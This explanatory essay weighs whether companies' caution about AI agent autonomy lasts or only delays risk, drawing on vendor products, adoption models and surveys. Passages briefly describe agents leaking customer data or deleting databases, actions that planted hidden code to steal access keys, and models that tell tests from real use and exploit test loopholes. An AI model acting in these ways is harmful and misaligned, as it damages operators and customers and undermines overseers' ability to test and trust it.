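# Does company caution slow dangerous AI agent autonomy, or only delay it?

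## AI agents, autonomy and how companies grant it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Given a request that a chatbot could only answer with text, an agent can update a record and send a confirmation. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding on or checking each step. The company using the agent largely chooses how much autonomy it has, and many companies allow little. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes enterprises where agents routinely book flights and handle customer service, but managers are too wary to let them make important decisions. People disagree about whether this caution keeps dangerous uses of agents rare or only delays them.

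Agents first came into use in software engineering. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made by customers' agents running on its Claude models. Almost half were for software work, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few percent at most. Anthropic later reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

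### From alarm to repair

*Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes how such agents can repair a software fault in production, meaning the live systems on which a company and its customers depend. An online service slows down at night and sets off a monitoring alarm. The first agent, DevOps Agent, compares performance figures, logs and the history of recent releases, identifies a cause and writes a repair plan. A few small programs pass the plan to a second agent, Kiro CLI, which writes code and here runs without a person operating it. Kiro edits a separate copy of the service's code. Automated checks then count the files it has changed, look for changes to files it may not touch and test the syntax. If the edit passes, the system opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for a colleague to review. Once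 a developer has read and approved it, the usual release process puts the new code into production.

AWS says that getting from alarm to repair takes minutes instead of hours, and that the developer's approval is the only manual step. This timing is probably a best case, because AWS sells both agents and built the demonstration on a sample application with scripted faults. Under a file of standing instructions, Kiro may change at most three files per repair. It may not create or delete files, or edit the release machinery or the instruction file itself. If the plan is ambiguous, it must change nothing. Some of these limits are only instructions to the model, while ordinary code enforces others after the edit.

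Some companies already run something similar. AWS reports that Property Finder gets from an alert to a pull request with a repair in 14 minutes. LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases and AI agents, describes in *Stories from the Factory Floor* three agents that also get from alert to pull request, without routine human intervention. Both accounts end at the pull request. *My pipeline inspector got hands* (Seifert, 2026) describes an agent that goes further. Its first version read the logs of failed data jobs and wrote a diagnosis. The new version edits the code, deploys it, reruns the job and undoes the change if that run fails.

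Other designs need even less prompting. Google's *AI in SRE* describes automated handlers that deal with many alerts on their own, with controls to prevent unwanted changes to production. *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions* (Smith, 2026) reports that a prototype from the Chinese lab DeepSeek runs continuously and can start fixing a bug without being asked.

### Autonomy as a setting

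Seifert's agent and the AWS chain do much the same work, but only one has a person between the edit and the live system. Whoever configures the agent decides whether to include that person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so the same agent can run at any of five levels depending on its user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can technically do and another for what the organisation allows, with capability informing permission but not determining it.

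Working products divide the setting into several smaller ones. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's counterpart to the AWS product, has separate settings for permissions and run mode. Permissions determine which systems and data the agent can reach and what it may do there, while the run mode determines whether it must ask before it acts. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can only read at first. The company using it may then grant write access to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, though Microsoft recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing.

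If the agent has write access and finds a service short of memory, in Review mode it proposes a restart, which an administrator approves or denies. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft's table of modes and permissions, an agent that lacks the necessary permissions has to ask a person for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode.

According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, which the company also recommends for production incidents. A new incident response plan, however, defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous, which makes approval partly a trial period.

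AWS took longer to let its agent change anything. DevOps Agent had read-only access until 25 August 2026, according to Takayama (2026) in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. (In the repair chain above, Kiro does the writing.) The ready-made permission policy for changes now allows nearly everything except actions on identities and credentials, but AWS treats this as an upper limit. An operator must approve each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that one operation. In Takayama's test, the agent repaired a broken network route after approval but could not restore a deleted firewall rule, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include it.

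Automated rules can replace some human checking. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent's code that checks every tool request against the security team's rules. AWS promises that Greenlight, a service it announced on 1 December 2026, will prove mathematically that an agent will stay within such rules. Wheatley presents Greenlight as a remedy for customers' wariness and for the complaint that human review defeats the purpose of automation. Such a proof covers only the rules as written, so if the company forgot one, the agent can still do the damage that rule would have prevented.

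These tools complicate the claim in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that higher autonomy comes only from less frequent or weaker outside direction or oversight. The claim is nearly true by definition when people do the overseeing, but a gateway that checks every request can stay just as strict while people oversee the agent less.

In Claude Code, the median stretch of unattended work lasts about 45 seconds, but Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers a deployment overhang, meaning that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. The inference is plausible, and it also suits a company that sells agents. Anthropic supports it partly with a loose comparison to research by METR, a group that tests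 AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a task would take a person rather than how long the agent runs, and Anthropic itself warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

The last setting is who can stop the agent. A programmer at the keyboard can interrupt Claude Code at any moment. When an alarm starts an agent at 3 a.m., there may be nobody watching, so stopping it depends on a rule or on somebody noticing in time.

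### What an agent can undo

An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state without too much expense or disruption. Restarting a system or changing code is usually reversible, but emailing a customer or leaking a record is not. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, but Claude did the classifying, and the figure counts actions without weighing how much harm each could do.

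Both cloud vendors treat deletion as a special case. Microsoft's agent blocks delete commands, and AWS's agent refuses them even when the customer's policy allows them and an operator has approved them. Other irreversible actions get less attention. Microsoft's Review mode requires approval for operations on the customer's cloud infrastructure, including a restart that a company can recover from in a minute. But the agent can send emails and post messages, which can't be recalled, without approval unless the customer adds a separate rule.

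### Ordinary and severe harm

Most of the stories that make managers nervous concern ordinary harm. Wheatley mentions agents that leaked customer data and agents that took critical databases offline or deleted them. A wrong payment is also ordinary harm. The loss falls mainly on the company that runs the agent and on its customers, and the company can usually contain it. Severe harm spreads further or is harder to correct. One example is a breach that spreads from one organisation to others through shared software or stolen credentials. Another is an agent that acts against its operator's intent across thousands of systems before anybody intervenes. A data leak can begin as ordinary harm and become severe.

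A company has reasons to avoid ordinary harm because it pays for outages and loses customers. Its reasons to avoid severe harm are weaker, because outsiders bear much of the harm (economists call this an externality). Severe harm is also rare, so a company may run an agent for years without any warning from experience.

The same precaution often helps against both. An agent that cannot write to production cannot wipe a database there or plant malicious code for others to pick up. But Seifert's automatic undo, which is a good defence against a bad repair, does not protect against stolen passwords.

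Anthropic's data allow a rough comparison of agent actions, scored from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Deploying bug fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, while a group of actions that planted hidden code to steal access keys averaged 6.0 and 8.0. Anthropic suspects that many actions like these were tests, and it could not see what customers had built around its models. A small number of groups combined high risk with high autonomy.

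An AI agent's autonomy is dangerous when its actions could cause serious or irreversible harm and there are no effective human or automated checks on them. The AWS repair chain doesn't meet this definition as long as the developer actually reads the pull request. It would if the same chain ran on a bank's payment system and the reviewer approved everything.

### Where a company can say no

Company caution is everything a company does to refuse, restrict, review or postpone the autonomy of the agents it uses. A retailer considering the AWS repair chain, for example, can first refuse at the point of purchase, either by declining the agent altogether or by buying it for diagnosis and leaving repairs to its engineers. Early customers have moved at different speeds. In testimonials that AWS publishes for the product, now called AWS Ops Agent, T-Mobile describes a continuing pilot, while Western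 Governors University says it put the agent into production before its preview launch.

Next, the retailer would do a security review before letting the agent into its systems. Its reviewers would probably like the agent's journal, which records every step and which the agent cannot alter afterwards. But AWS says the agent does not filter personal data out of its summaries, so the reviewers might refuse access until somebody removes that data from the logs. They could also insist on a narrower policy than the ready-made one, which AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* describes as granting "elevated permissions" for changes that an operator has approved.

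If the agent passes, the retailer's engineers choose its permissions and decide which actions need approval. They can refuse autonomy only in part. For example, they might let the agent repair the test systems alone but require a person's approval before it touches the checkout. They can revisit that choice at any time.

When the retailer renews its insurance, the insurer may ask how it uses agents, raise the premium, or add an exclusion, which is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The retailer must then restrict the agent or bear that risk itself.

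A company's last chance to reconsider an agent's autonomy comes after an incident. If an agent's repair breaks a retailer's checkout, the retailer can stop the agent from making changes, require approval for that type of repair, or correct one rule and carry on as before.

### Brake or delay

Companies that refuse or restrict AI agent autonomy may reduce the amount of dangerous autonomy in the world, or they may only delay it. Finding out which requires comparing what happens with what would have happened without their caution.

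One answer is that company caution has a lasting effect on dangerous autonomy. Companies that refuse to grant agents autonomy force vendors to build better limits, and they hand over risky actions only once the risk has fallen, if ever. Some actions will always require a human decision because no saving is worth the possible loss.

The opposing view is that caution only delays dangerous autonomy. On this view, a company refuses to grant an agent autonomy until a competitor gains an advantage or the approvals become tiresome, then grants it with the danger largely unchanged. Meanwhile, agents keep spreading in places where cautious companies have no say.

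## How to tell a lasting brake from a delay

If caution only delays dangerous autonomy, much of the harm it prevents this year will turn up later. Checking that means adding up harm across years. Let A(t) be the amount of dangerous autonomy in year t, measured by how much risky action agents take unchecked. Let r(t) be the expected harm per unit of such action. Total harm is then

A(1)r(1) + A(2)r(2) + A(3)r(3) + …

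A company can lower either factor. Refusing an agent or checking each of its requests through a gateway lowers A. An automatic undo lowers r, because mistakes then do less harm. In the sum, a hundred small losses can equal one large loss. This is a weakness for judging severe harm, but the sum is good enough to tell a brake from a delay.

Caution can have four outcomes, and two of them, ceilings and conditions, are lasting brakes. A ceiling permanently keeps A below the level it would otherwise reach. A condition lets A rise only once r has fallen. A pure delay moves the whole path of A to a later date. A catch-up also begins as a delay, but A then jumps to the level it would have reached anyway.

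### A six-year example

Suppose that without caution A would be 10, 30, 60, 90, 100 and 100 over six years, and then stay at 100. If r is fixed at 1, each year's harm equals A.

| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 390 |
| One-year delay | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 290 |
| Ceiling of 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
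| Condition (A stays at 10 until r halves) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Catch-up in year 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 330 |

Under the delay, yearly harm still reaches 100, while the ceiling limits it to 40. The delay prevents a one-time amount of harm equal to one year of full use. That is about a quarter of the total after six years, so counting over a short period makes the delay look like a brake. Over twenty years, the delay cuts total harm only from 1,790 to 1,690, while the ceiling cuts it to 760.

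Delay does better if r falls whether or not this company uses agents, for example by 30% a year as vendors build better limits and researchers find better defences. Six-year harm is then 132 without caution and 81 with a one-year delay. Over the whole future, the delay cuts harm by exactly 30%, because every action happens a year later, when it is 30% less harmful. A pure delay can therefore be well worth having even though A ends up just as high.

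When r falls at that speed, the condition is hard to tell from a delay. Risk has halved by year 3, so the company lets A start climbing, and from then on A follows the same path as under the one-year delay. The two differ only if risk doesn't fall. In that case the condition holds A at 10, for a six-year total of 60, while under the delay A still climbs to 100.

The last case is the worst one for delay. Suppose that r falls only through use, because companies discover what goes wrong by letting agents act. The first 100 units of action cost 1 each and every later unit costs 0.2. Without caution the company gets through those 100 units by the end of year 3, and with a one-year delay by the end of year 4. They cost 100 either way, so the delay removes none of the cost of learning. (The six-year total does drop, from 158 to 138, but only because one year of the later, cheaper use now falls outside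 the window.)

### Why a catch-up can be worse than no delay

At a fixed r, even the catch-up in the table causes less total harm than no caution. But it can cause more if the jump itself raises r. Suppose harm per unit doubles in year 4, because the company goes straight to powerful agents without having practised on weaker ones, and then returns to 1. Total harm is then 430, compared with 390 for a company that started early and learned as it went.

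A temporary delay is a real worry because agents improve quickly while it lasts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the length of tasks that agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a one-year delay covers nearly three doublings, so agents at the end of it can handle tasks about seven times as long. An agent trusted with a longer task can also get further into a mistake before anyone checks. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more harm, though, and METR draws its tasks mainly from software work and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

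Bostrom (2026) describes the same danger on a larger scale in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If governments paused AI development while hardware and algorithms kept improving, lifting the pause could set off a jump riskier than steady progress would have been. People would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. OpenAI likewise favors a gradual transition over a sudden one in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Companies that refuse agents are in much the same position as the governments in Bostrom's example, because AI developers keep improving the agents in the meantime and the deployment overhang grows.

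A simulation gives some reason to expect sudden jumps in adoption. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), 10,000 simulated people can work with or without AI. As AI improves, few of them use it until its benefit crosses a threshold, and then adoption rises abruptly. The faster AI improves, the more useful it has to become before adoption takes off, because the small group of early users needs time to grow. When the benefit falls again, people are slow to return to working without AI. The simulation shows how a catch-up could happen, but it models individuals following simple rules, so it doesn't establish how likely one is among companies.

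A company that waits may also be able to buy better tools, such as AWS's gateway for checking agents' requests. If it uses them, r may be lower in the year of its jump than it was for the companies that moved first.

### Learning by waiting

Much of the answer therefore depends on what makes r fall. Two economic models of AI adoption differ on this and have different implications for delay.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster.

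Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends mostly on their assumption about learning. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming. As long as nothing happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is how quickly a real disaster would tend to arrive. This rate doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns as much by waiting as by adopting. They defend this as a simplification, since people can come to recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

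A sector should switch to the new technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the chance of being unable to switch back. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. Others should follow as μ, the estimated chance of a disaster, falls, slowly at first and then faster. In one example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, the disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

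A better technology spreads more slowly in this model, which seems odd, but r explains why. The expected damage from using the technology falls as μ falls and rises as capability grows. With the numbers above, the expected damage initially falls by only about 1.4% a year in the slower case and 0.2% in the faster one, far below the 30% in the six-year example. At those rates, waiting for the risk to fall by itself would take a very long time.

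Private firms do not wait that long, because outsiders bear part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, because a use that is dangerous for the public can be quite safe for the firm that profits from it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use can correct this if it is set sector by sector. They also suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the rest free to choose. If they are right, company caution ends too soon, because each firm stops holding back when its own risk looks acceptable.

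### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, keeps the uncertainty about harm but changes how people learn about it. A planner chooses how much AI society adopts in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI turns out to be harmful, also causes larger damage d. The chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of AI adopted, so the planner learns nothing with no adoption and learns the truth with full adoption. Gans calls it "lab learning" when people learn the answer just by waiting.

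Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Let b be 1 and d be 3, and let the second period count for 90% as much as the first. If there were nothing to learn, the planner should adopt only when the probability of harm, again μ, is below one in three. With learning by use, adopting fully in the first period is worth

1 − 3μ + 0.9(1 − μ)

because the planner keeps the technology only if it proves harmless. This is positive for any μ up to about 49%. A planner who expects to lose in the first period may still do well to go ahead, because the information is worth more than the loss. Delay loses its point, as it did for the first 100 units in the six-year example.

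If adoption cannot be reversed, learning by use can lower or raise the best initial level of adoption, depending on how likely the planner thinks harm is. At a 30% chance of harm, a planner with nothing to learn would adopt fully, but one who learns by use should start at about 59% adoption, because full adoption could not be undone. At a 35% chance, the planner would otherwise not adopt at all, but should start at about 46% to learn. (These figures follow from the model's payoffs, not from the thresholds printed in the 2024 manuscript, which contain algebra errors.) So even when people learn only by use, irreversible harm is a reason for a planner who would otherwise adopt fully to hold back.

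The model has one planner and no competing firms. It also assumes that the planner acts on bad news, but a company that has rebuilt its customer service around agents may not want to hear bad news about them.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can increase its use of a technology but never reduce it. Both wider use and the passage of time bring information, and some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a while. In this model, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how much use can grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. This holds whatever the firm privately learns and however far its interests depart from society's. Among the rules that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would still want to keep later on. Going slowly has a further benefit if people use the time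 to make the technology safer, especially since harm may be harder to fix at a large scale. A company could limit its own agents in the same way, which would amount to a condition applied in small steps.

### Which kind of learning fits agents

AI developers tend to favour learning through deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI progresses continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI earns its money from deployment, so we would expect it to argue this.

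Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on the same side in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts. They report that testing models before release has become less reliable because models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A company that waits for laboratory results doesn't learn about the faults the laboratory misses. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that evidence of AI's risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, which counts against Gans's assumption that enough use will reveal the harm.

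The answer probably differs by type of harm. When an agent breaks a retailer's checkout, the retailer notices within minutes and can restore the old version, so it can learn from using the agent quickly and with little harm. Gans's reversible case describes this situation fairly well. If an agent leaks passwords, the leak can't be undone and may go unnoticed for months. Acemoglu and Lensman's worry about being unable to switch back fits this situation better, and the case for waiting is stronger.

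Companies can also learn from supervised use, which neither model includes. A counts only unchecked action, so a company can let an agent propose hundreds of repairs, have engineers approve or reject each one, and learn from the results while A stays near zero. Microsoft's advice to watch an agent's proposals for a few weeks before letting it act alone is a short version of this. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when firms should adopt AI, likewise finds that piloting makes sense if what the firm learns will still be useful when the next generation of models arrives. Supervised use won't reveal faults that appear only when no one is there to catch them, but it weakens the claim that companies must accept dangerous autonomy to learn about it.

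How long to wait depends on how fast safety improves. In Bostrom's model of a single risky launch, it is best to launch early if safety progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, or very slow, because a long wait is nearly useless. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate. A company faces many small launches and may lose ground to competitors with each month it waits, but it should still ask what will be safer by the end of the wait and who is working to make it safer.

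### Signs of each outcome

The outcomes differ in ways an outsider could observe, given access to a company's records.

| Outcome | What happens to refusals | What happens to unreviewed action | What happens to controls after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The company keeps refusing certain actions as agents improve | It levels off below what agents could do | They stay |
| Condition | The company lifts a refusal after a passed test or a new safeguard | It rises in steps and can fall again | They stay, and tighten if risk rises |
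| Pure delay | The company lifts refusals though the risk is the same | It follows the path of earlier adopters, some time later | They settle where they would have been without the wait |
| Catch-up | The company lifts many refusals at once | It jumps | They are missing, or date from weaker agents |

A reversed refusal proves little by itself, because companies reverse refusals under three of the four outcomes. What changed between the refusal and the reversal is more useful to know. Suppose a retailer refuses to let an agent repair its checkout, then agrees a year later. The refusal worked as a condition if the agent can now change only a few settings and an automated check blocks everything else. It was a delay if the agent has the same access as in the original proposal and the only change is that a rival has started using one.

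Levelling off can also mislead. In the six-year example, A levels off at 100 without any caution because the company has no more work to hand over. Identifying a ceiling requires finding actions that agents could perform but the company still reserves for people. Timing matters too, because in year 3 of the example a company that will later catch up looks exactly like one that is holding to a condition.

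Counting the companies that have deployed agents is a poor substitute for any of this. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* points out that a firm with many pilots may be failing to commit or may be building a valuable skill, and its deployment status won't show which. The count is even worse as a measure of risk, because a company can deploy a thousand agents that only read logs and have an A of zero, while a company with one agent that has full access to its payment system may have a high A.

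The clearest test comes when an agent fails a safety check shortly before the company plans to give it more freedom. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. A company that makes passing a condition will withhold that freedom until the agent passes, however long that takes, while a company that is only delaying will grant it on the planned date anyway.

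## Managers' reluctance: what companies say and what they deploy

A manager has to want an agent before anyone reviews its security or sets its permissions. This is usually the person responsible for a process such as refunds or payroll, who can keep an agent out by never asking for one. Such reluctance leaves few records, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, which seem to contradict each other. In some, hardly any company trusts agents with important work, while in others most companies already let AI act without approval.

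### A manager's sums

A manager weighs what an agent would gain against what it might cost, but the manager's own gains and costs differ from the company's. Suppose an agent would save a retailer $400,000 a year, with a 2% chance each year of causing an outage that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so the company comes out $300,000 ahead. The manager who approves the agent might get a $10,000 bonus, and would lose a job worth $600,000 if the outage happened. For the manager, the expected result is

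$10,000 − 0.02 × $600,000 = −$2,000

so the manager says no.

Two changes could reverse that answer. If better limits on the agent cut the chance of an outage to 1%, the manager expects to gain $4,000 and approves. But the manager will also approve an agent that is as risky as before if refusing it becomes bad for their career. A 3% chance of losing the same job for being slow with AI is an expected loss of $18,000, which is more than the expected loss from approving the agent. Caution holds back deployment until the agent is safer in the first case, but only delays it in the second. Neither calculation includes harm to people outside the company.

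Managers face pressure both to hold back AI agents and to adopt them. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, quotes Rob Hornby of the consultancy AlixPartners on banks that fear hacks, or having to pay when an agent buys something a customer didn't want. Hornby says companies that might be liable are "just stopping the activity". In the same article, an executive recruiter says some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership because those people can't adapt to AI. Recruiters profit from such replacements, so the figure may be too high, but managers who hear it will weigh the risks of caution differently.

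A manager rarely knows how likely an agent is to cause an outage. The agent may have done well in the vendor's demonstration, but the company's own data are messier and its systems older. A pilot lets the manager tell the board that the company is using agents, while limiting the damage the agent can do. Giving agents only low-stakes tasks does the same. Managers who worry about being blamed either for an outage or for not using agents would therefore run many pilots and few live systems.

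### Slow for reasons other than danger

Agents also stall because they cost too much, the company's data or software isn't ready, or staff don't want them. These obstacles can keep dangerous autonomy low for years, but they don't depend on how risky the agent is. A retailer that has put off an agent because its stock records are unreliable will go ahead once it has fixed them, whether or not the agent is any safer.

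Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, some of which had shelved systems that worked. Danger doesn't come up in any of the accounts described here. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), retells several cases. A developer at a law firm took less than a week to build an agent that let lawyers request conflict-of-interest checks in plain language. The new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who run the checks. The staff objected, and the firm went back to its old procedure. In another case, an accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' pension contributions reached the right funds, a job that had taken up to 80 hours. Colleagues liked the prototype, but an outside contractor had to build the full version, and months later nobody was using it. The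 Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), adds a large law firm whose operations director planned to build a recruitment dashboard in-house but dropped the idea after adding up the costs.

In another case, more relevant to safety, a company had an agent assess applications against its policies and pass each result to a human reviewer. The company wanted every reviewer to handle twice as many applications, and it cut the following year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. The reviewers resisted, and the company considered gift cards as an incentive. Doubling their caseload would roughly halve the time for each check. The reviewers were presumably trying to avoid a heavier workload, but their resistance also protected the human check on the agent.

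The interviews can't show how common each obstacle is. Anthropic did not pick the companies at random and interviewed only its own customers, so any company that had rejected AI as too dangerous was missing.

Rankings of obstacles don't settle the matter either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports that 71% of executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion saw organisational readiness as the main limit on AI's performance, while 11% blamed the technology. "Readiness" could include almost anything, from untrained staff to missing safeguards. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) reports a forecast by the analyst firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because they lack cost control, demonstrated value or risk control. Only risk control concerns danger.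 *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) collects a similar mixture of barriers from earlier research, including old and proprietary systems, unpredictable output, confidentiality and the need for human oversight.

Some causes belong on both lists. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* ranks uncertain returns first among the reasons companies stay in pilots, but behind them is what the firm calls the "trust tax", the cost of logging every autonomous action and being able to defend it to an auditor. That cost is currently too high, so caution about danger appears as an expense. If logging becomes cheap, agents will get more freedom and companies will also have a better record of what the agents do, which comes close to making that record a condition of autonomy.

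Managers may not know exactly why they are reluctant. When they say "our data isn't ready," it can be true and also be a polite way to refuse something that worries people.

### What the surveys found

Most of the surveys reached the public through the trade press. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, reports one by the research arm of Harvard Business Review, and Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* reports one by the consultancy Deloitte. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, describe the same survey by the security company Illumio, so their figures don't confirm each other. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes one by the research firm Vanson Bourne.

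| Survey | Date | Who answered | Who paid, and what they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review | July 2025, published in December | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide | Workato and AWS, which sell automation and agents |
| Deloitte | Late 2025 | More than 3,200 business and IT leaders at large organisations | Deloitte, which advises companies on AI |
| Illumio | Published in October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | Illumio, which sells tools that limit what systems can reach |
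| Vanson Bourne | Published in November 2026 | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Apparently Avanade, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI |

The Harvard survey shows companies' earlier caution. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. Nine percent had fully deployed agents, about half were piloting or exploring them, and 10% had considered agents and decided against them. Security and privacy were the most cited obstacles, but at only 31%, ahead of the quality of data output at 23%. Only 12% of respondents said their companies' risk and governance controls were fully in place, yet 72% believed the benefits of agents outweighed the risks.

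A few months later, a quarter of the organisations in Deloitte's survey had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into production, and more than half expected to do so within several months. Nearly three quarters planned to deploy agents within two years, but only about a fifth had an established way of governing them. Respondents said that integration, security reviews and compliance checks made up much of the work of moving from experiment to production, which again is partly caution and partly ordinary engineering.

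By autumn 2026, companies reported giving AI much more autonomy. Illumio found that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions or take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The Vanson Bourne survey covered five kinds of AI. For each kind, between 54% and 59% of respondents said their team's systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents. Most respondents (87%) wanted faster authorisation for AI projects to keep their companies competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted better approval, monitoring and control.

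### How both sets of answers can be true

The 6% and 70% figures, from little more than a year apart, measure different things, so they don't show that trust in agents rose by that much. The 6% were companies that trusted agents fully with their most important processes. A company could join the 70% by letting AI make one kind of decision that a person used to approve, such as refunds under $20, even if it didn't fully trust agents with its most important processes.

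The answers to Illumio's follow-up questions support this reading. Only 29% of respondents were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access permissions. So most of the 70% must have been thinking of something milder.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* reports a finding by the monitoring company Dynatrace that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make in large enterprises. This doesn't contradict Illumio's 70%, because Dynatrace's figure is a share of decisions while Illumio's is a share of companies. A company whose staff verify two thirds of its agents' decisions still leaves a third unverified, so it could truthfully say that it has delegated some.

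Broad definitions add to the confusion. Vanson Bourne's five kinds of AI include robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps such as copying figures from an invoice into a ledger. Companies ran such software without approvals long before agents existed. A system that acts within defined rules may also have an effective automated check, in which case it isn't dangerous autonomy. Forrester found that three quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production beyond what it calls "agentish" chatbots.

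Even one sponsor's survey results can change sharply from quarter to quarter. *Context Engineering* (2026) gives figures from the consultancy KPMG, which surveyed 130 executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The share that had deployed agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, then fell to 26% in the fourth. If each round had about 130 randomly chosen respondents, chance could explain a fall of up to about 12 points, but this one was 16. KPMG says leaders had moved on from their first pilots to building agent systems more professionally. That could mean that many deployments in the 42% were really pilots, or that companies withdrew live agents to rebuild them. If they withdrew live agents, caution would have reduced autonomy for a while, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

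Readers also tend to mistake plans for deployment. The three quarters that Deloitte reported had only planned to deploy agents, and half of the Harvard sample were "piloting or exploring", which could mean as little as watching a demonstration.

Respondents also differ in what they know. Vanson Bourne asked managers about their own teams, and the managers reported what they believe their software does. An IT or security specialist might know better, but would also have more reason to report a problem that calls for a larger security budget.

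Finally, most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they found. Illumio's product limits what systems can reach, and its survey shows companies giving agents authority without limits. Workato and AWS sell ways to run agents under control, and their survey shows companies held back by a lack of control. The answers may still be true, but a sponsor can influence a result just by choosing what to ask, so a finding against the sponsor's interest deserves more weight. For example, Illumio sells network segmentation, but only 27% of its respondents said the most capable AI had made segmentation more important.

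### Official statistics as a check

The US Census Bureau has no product to sell, and its survey of business trends is far larger. About 117,000 businesses answered its extra questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The response rate was only about 10%, so the businesses that answered may not be typical.

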